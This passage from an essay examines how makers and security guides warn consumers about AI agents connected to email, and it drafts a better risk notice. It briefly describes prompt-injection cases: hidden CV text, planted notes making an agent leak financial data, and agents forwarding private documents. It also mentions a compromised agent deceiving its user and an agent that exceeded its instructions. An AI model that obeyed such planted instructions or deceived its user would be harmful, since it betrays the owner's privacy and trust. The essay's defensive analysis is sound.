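Consumer guides give firmer advice on what to do, though it is sometimes too demanding for their readers. Malwarebytes' *OpenClaw* (2026) gives six recommendations, based on a list from Microsoft. The first is to run the agent in a "sandboxed VM or container" with "default-deny egress", which means the agent can contact only approved addresses. The last is to run anti-malware software, which Malwarebytes sells. The company admits that readers may find the list too technical and explains that using such an agent safely is still an experimental and technical process. That explanation may be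 the guide's most useful point, because readers who can't follow the first recommendation can conclude that the product isn't ready for them.

IMDA's *Case Study* (2026), the Singapore regulator's guide to OpenClaw, makes more than 20 recommendations. Some are for companies, but the guide doesn't give home users a separate short list. It does state the best principle in any of these documents, which is that accepting the risk of giving OpenClaw more capabilities "should be an intentional decision", not the result of overlooking a default setting. By that standard, a notice has failed if the user clicks through it and can't say afterwards what she accepted.

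| Source | What could happen | How likely | What could be lost | What to do | What the speaker admits not knowing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, launch announcement | – | – | – | Choose what the agent may do with email | – |
| OpenAI, December 2025 | The agent forwards tax documents | – | Private documents, money, files | Three precautions | Whether a full fix will ever exist |
| David C | Hidden text in a CV gets its author an interview | – | Whatever the agent's tools allow | Design steps for developers | Whether a full fix will ever exist |
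| Malwarebytes | Malware copies an agent's keys | – | Control of the owner's accounts | Six technical steps | – |
| IMDA | Planted notes make the agent copy out financial data | – | Money, embarrassment | More than 20 recommendations | How agents may behave in new situations |

None of these practitioners estimates how likely an attack is. That is partly to their credit, since nobody has a reliable figure and an invented one would be worse. But they also don't tell readers that the figure is missing. OpenAI and David C admit uncertainty about the fix, but not about the likelihood of an attack, which is the uncertainty that matters most to an ordinary email user.

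Long lists of advice were a problem well before AI agents. Elissa Redmiles and colleagues (2020) collected 1,264 online documents giving security and privacy advice, found 374 different recommendations in them, and had 1,586 users and 41 security professionals rate them. Most users thought most of the advice was at least somewhat actionable and comprehensible, but hardly anyone could say what to leave out. The professionals considered 89% of the recommendations effective and placed 118 of them among the top five things that users should do. The researchers called this a "crisis of advice prioritization".

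OpenAI gives Atlas users three precautions, few enough to manage, but doesn't rank them. It tells them to limit the sites on which the agent is logged in, review confirmation requests carefully, and avoid broad requests such as "review my emails and take whatever action is needed". A user with time for only one should limit logins, which is by far the strongest precaution because it still works after an attacker has fooled the agent. Reviewing confirmation requests depends on attention that people often don't have. Avoiding broad requests takes no effort, but OpenAI concedes that it only makes attacks harder.

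### Where the usual comparisons mislead

People explain agents by comparing them to familiar things. Rick Wash's 2010 study of 33 home computer users suggests that the choice of comparison matters. In interviews, he found eight simple models of viruses and hackers that people used to decide which advice they could ignore. For example, someone who thought hackers pursue only rich or important victims saw little reason to protect a home computer. A comparison used to explain agents will likewise imply a precaution, which may be the wrong one.

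The most popular analogy compares the agent to a new employee. Malwarebytes calls OpenClaw an "over-eager intern" with a long memory and no real understanding of what should stay private. The comparison conveys that the agent means no harm and that its owner should start it on small jobs. It also implies that trust can grow with experience, which is a riskier lesson to draw. An intern who handles a small inbox well for weeks will probably manage a larger one, but Summer Yue's agent failed with a larger inbox after weeks of handling a small one well.

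OpenAI wants people to eventually trust the agent as they would a "highly competent, security-aware colleague or friend". Willison had already objected to this framing in October 2025. He would let a friend use his logged-in browser only because the friend would face social consequences for abusing his trust, whereas nobody can hold an AI system accountable.

Giving an agent access to email is a bit like handing over the house keys. The comparison conveys how much access is involved, and people are rightly careful about who gets their keys. It understates the worst case, though. A homeowner can change the locks, but nobody can take back a message that a stranger has already copied. A mailbox that receives password resets also gives access to many other accounts, whereas a house key opens one house. The comparison also makes the choice seem all or nothing. Email access can be limited to reading,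 while most keys can't restrict what their holder does inside.

OpenAI prefers to compare prompt injection to phishing and other scams. The comparison shows that attackers adapt, that defences can improve without ever being finished, and that people go on using email anyway. The Decoder objected that it shifts responsibility onto users, who can learn to recognize a scam, whereas only OpenAI can find a technical fix for prompt injection. This is a little unfair to OpenAI, which devoted most of its post to its own work and only the end to what users should do, but it does identify the comparison's main flaw. A phishing email has to fool the person who reads it, so she has a chance to notice. An email that hijacks her agent may contain nothing she would ever see, in which case knowing how to spot suspicious links won't help her.

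Practitioners compare agents with cars because cars are dangerous and nearly everyone uses them. But the risk of driving is well measured. In the United States, about 1.2 people die for every 100 million miles driven, and insurers can price the risk. Nobody has measured the risk of using agents, so the comparison is more reassuring than it should be. Drivers also have to pass a test, while Meta advertises that Muse has "no learning curve".

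David C's main point is that comparisons can mislead specialists too. Many security professionals hear "prompt injection", think of SQL injection, and assume that a similar fix must exist. SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010, and better defaults made them rare only after a decade of data leaks. David C fears a similar wave of breaches if developers add language models to everything based on that assumption.

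The NCSC article instead uses the "confused deputy", an old term for a program that someone without its privileges tricks into misusing them. David C calls language models "inherently confusable". "Confused deputy" is too obscure for a consumer notice, but the notice could easily describe the agent as an assistant who can't reliably tell your instructions from a stranger's. That description implies the right precaution, limiting what the assistant can do. It doesn't convey how often the confusion occurs, and probably no comparison can.

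### How people read words, numbers and doubts

When nobody has a number for a risk, words such as "rare" or "unlikely" can mislead readers. David Budescu and colleagues (2009) gave 223 people sentences from a report by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which defines "very likely" as a probability above 90% and "very unlikely" as one below 10%. Readers took both terms to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the panel intended. Their interpretations also varied widely, partly according to what they already believed about the climate. Printing the numerical range beside each word helped. Budescu and colleagues (2014) later found the same pattern across 24 countries.

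The error could be much larger for a rare event. Peter Knapp and colleagues (2004) told 120 heart patients about the side effects of a drug they were taking. Patients who read that pancreatitis was a "rare" side effect put their own chance of getting it at 18% on average. Those who saw the actual figure, 0.04%, estimated 2.1%. An agent maker that calls attacks "rare" could badly frighten some customers, and would give the others nothing they could check.

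If makers publish figures, the format will matter. Ulrich Hoffrage and Gerd Gigerenzer (1998) asked 48 doctors to work out what a positive test result meant for a patient. The doctors got 10% of the answers right when given percentages and 46% when given natural frequencies, which are counts of people from one starting group. Counts also make it easier to see how about 98% of a filter's alerts could be false. For example, if a filter checks 10,000 texts and flags the one attack and about 50 harmless texts, about one alert in 51 is real.

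Natural frequencies help less than their reputation suggests. Michelle McDowell and Perke Jacobs (2017) combined the results of many experiments and found that people solved about 24% of the problems with natural frequencies and 4% with percentages, so most answers were still wrong. Percentages can do just as well for a single risk that involves no chain of reasoning, as Steven Woloshin and Lisa Schwartz (2011) found when they tested ways of presenting a drug's benefits and harms on 2,944 adults. The worst format changed the size of the group from one line to the next.

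A risk can also feel bigger when it is stated for a larger group. Kimihiko Yamagishi (1997) found that people rated a disease as riskier when it killed 1,286 people out of 10,000 than when it killed 24.14 out of 100, although the second is almost twice as deadly. Reuters cites an estimate that Muse had about 2.8 million downloads in its first two weeks. If one user in 10,000 lost money, Meta could say "one in 10,000" and a critic could say "280 people", and both would be correct. A fair notice would give the risk as a rate per 10,000 users per year and as a percentage, and would never change the group size.

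For now, an honest company has to tell users that the likelihood is unknown, and it may worry that they will trust it less as a result. Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues (2020) ran five experiments, one of them on the BBC News website, with 5,780 people in total. They showed people figures on subjects such as unemployment and migration, with or without a statement of uncertainty. People noticed the uncertainty, but they trusted the number and its source only slightly less. Most of that decrease came from vague verbal statements, for example that a figure might be somewhat higher or lower, while numerical ranges reduced trust little or not at all.

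This encouraging finding doesn't quite apply to agent makers, because Van der Bles and colleagues always gave people a best estimate and agent makers don't have one. They are closer to someone admitting that the evidence is poor. Claudia Schneider and colleagues (2021) found that people trusted health advice during the pandemic less when they learned that it rested on low-quality evidence. That could be the right response, since a user who becomes more cautious on learning that nobody has measured the risk has understood the notice.

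### What people notice about agents

There is much less research on what people understand about agents in particular. In the closest recent study, *Privacy Leakage Overshadowed by Views of AI* (2025), Zhiping Zhang, Bingcan Guo and Tianshi Li asked 300 people to write replies to messages and then compare them with an agent's replies. The agent's replies revealed more private information. Many people preferred them anyway or thought both were fine, so the share of harmful disclosures would have risen from 15.7% to 55.0%. Participants could see the leaked information, and no attacker was trying to hide it.

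Hardly anyone in *Are You Sure?* spotted a compromised agent's deception either, so a notice should probably give users a decision they can make before the agent starts work instead of telling them to watch for leaks. None of these studies asked owners what they think could happen to a connected mailbox, so we don't know which misunderstandings a notice most needs to correct.

### A notice for someone connecting an email account

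"Muse can and will still make mistakes" is honest, but a person about to connect her mailbox can't do anything with it. She might picture a clumsy sentence in a draft. This version is for a personal agent that, like Muse, lets its user choose between reading mail and also sending it:

> If you connect your email, a stranger could send you a message that tricks the agent into giving them your private messages. We have no reliable figure for how often this happens. At worst, they could read everything in this mailbox and use it to reset your other passwords, including your bank's. You can't take back a message that someone has copied. We recommend **Read only** unless you need the agent to send mail, because it makes theft harder, though not impossible. It's worth reconsidering this setup if confidential mail starts arriving here, if you give the agent a payment card, or if it does something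 you didn't ask for.

The first sentence replaces "mistakes" with one event the reader can picture, as OpenAI does with its example of tax documents. It leaves out the accidental deletion of mail, which may well be more common than theft. That omission matters, but it can be defended because the recommended setting can help with both. Google, for example, lets an app ask for permission to read Gmail without permission to send or delete anything. If the agent's maker uses that permission, the agent can't send or delete Gmail messages, even if it follows a planted instruction or forgets one from the user.

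The second sentence avoids "rare" and "unlikely" because of what Budescu and Knapp found. It is short and specific about what is missing because vague admissions did the most damage in the experiments by van der Bles and colleagues. A company that has counted incidents in its own records should give the count instead. CBS News quotes the security expert Hed Kovetz as saying that agents "could be taken advantage of" or exceed their instructions. This is true, but readers can't tell from "could" whether anyone has counted such incidents.

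The worst loss in the notice comes from David C's exercise of imagining the attacker in control of the agent's tools. The notice mentions password resets because people tend to think of a mailbox as a collection of letters and forget that it opens their other accounts. A good argument against describing the worst loss is that a vivid example could scare the teacher away from connecting a mailbox full of newsletters. Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee (2001) asked people what they would pay to avoid a painful electric shock. The typical answer was $7 when the chance of a shock was 1% and $10 when it was 99%, so the thought of the shock led people to largely ignore the odds. The phrase "in this mailbox" is meant to make the teacher think about what hers contains, though it may not be enough.

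The notice recommends only one setting, read-only access, because Redmiles and colleagues found that even professionals can't prioritize a long list. It doesn't promise safety because a hijacked agent that can't send email may still be able to send information out through a web page. Read-only access is the best choice on that screen, but connecting a separate mailbox that receives only bills would protect the teacher better. That would take her half an hour, though, and people asked to spend that long at sign-up will probably just click "Continue".

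The last paragraph follows from IMDA's principle. A deliberate decision in September can become an overlooked default by spring, when the same mailbox has begun to receive letters from a hospital. The three occasions are concrete so that the user can recognize them. Users probably won't remember them months later, but the product could help by showing the notice again when the user adds a card.

Nobody has tested this notice, and the evidence behind it comes mostly from climate reports, medicine leaflets and news articles. A maker could test it quickly by showing half of its new users the old wording and half the new, recording how many choose read-only access, and asking both groups a week later what could happen to their mail. If 30% choose read-only with the old wording, about 360 people in each group would usually be enough to detect a rise to 40%. The trial should also count the people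 who decide not to connect at all and ask what is in their mailboxes, because the notice should put off the solicitor but not the teacher. The trial would be too small to show whether the notice prevents thefts. If one user in 10,000 suffered a theft each year, there would be about one theft every 14 years among 720 people.
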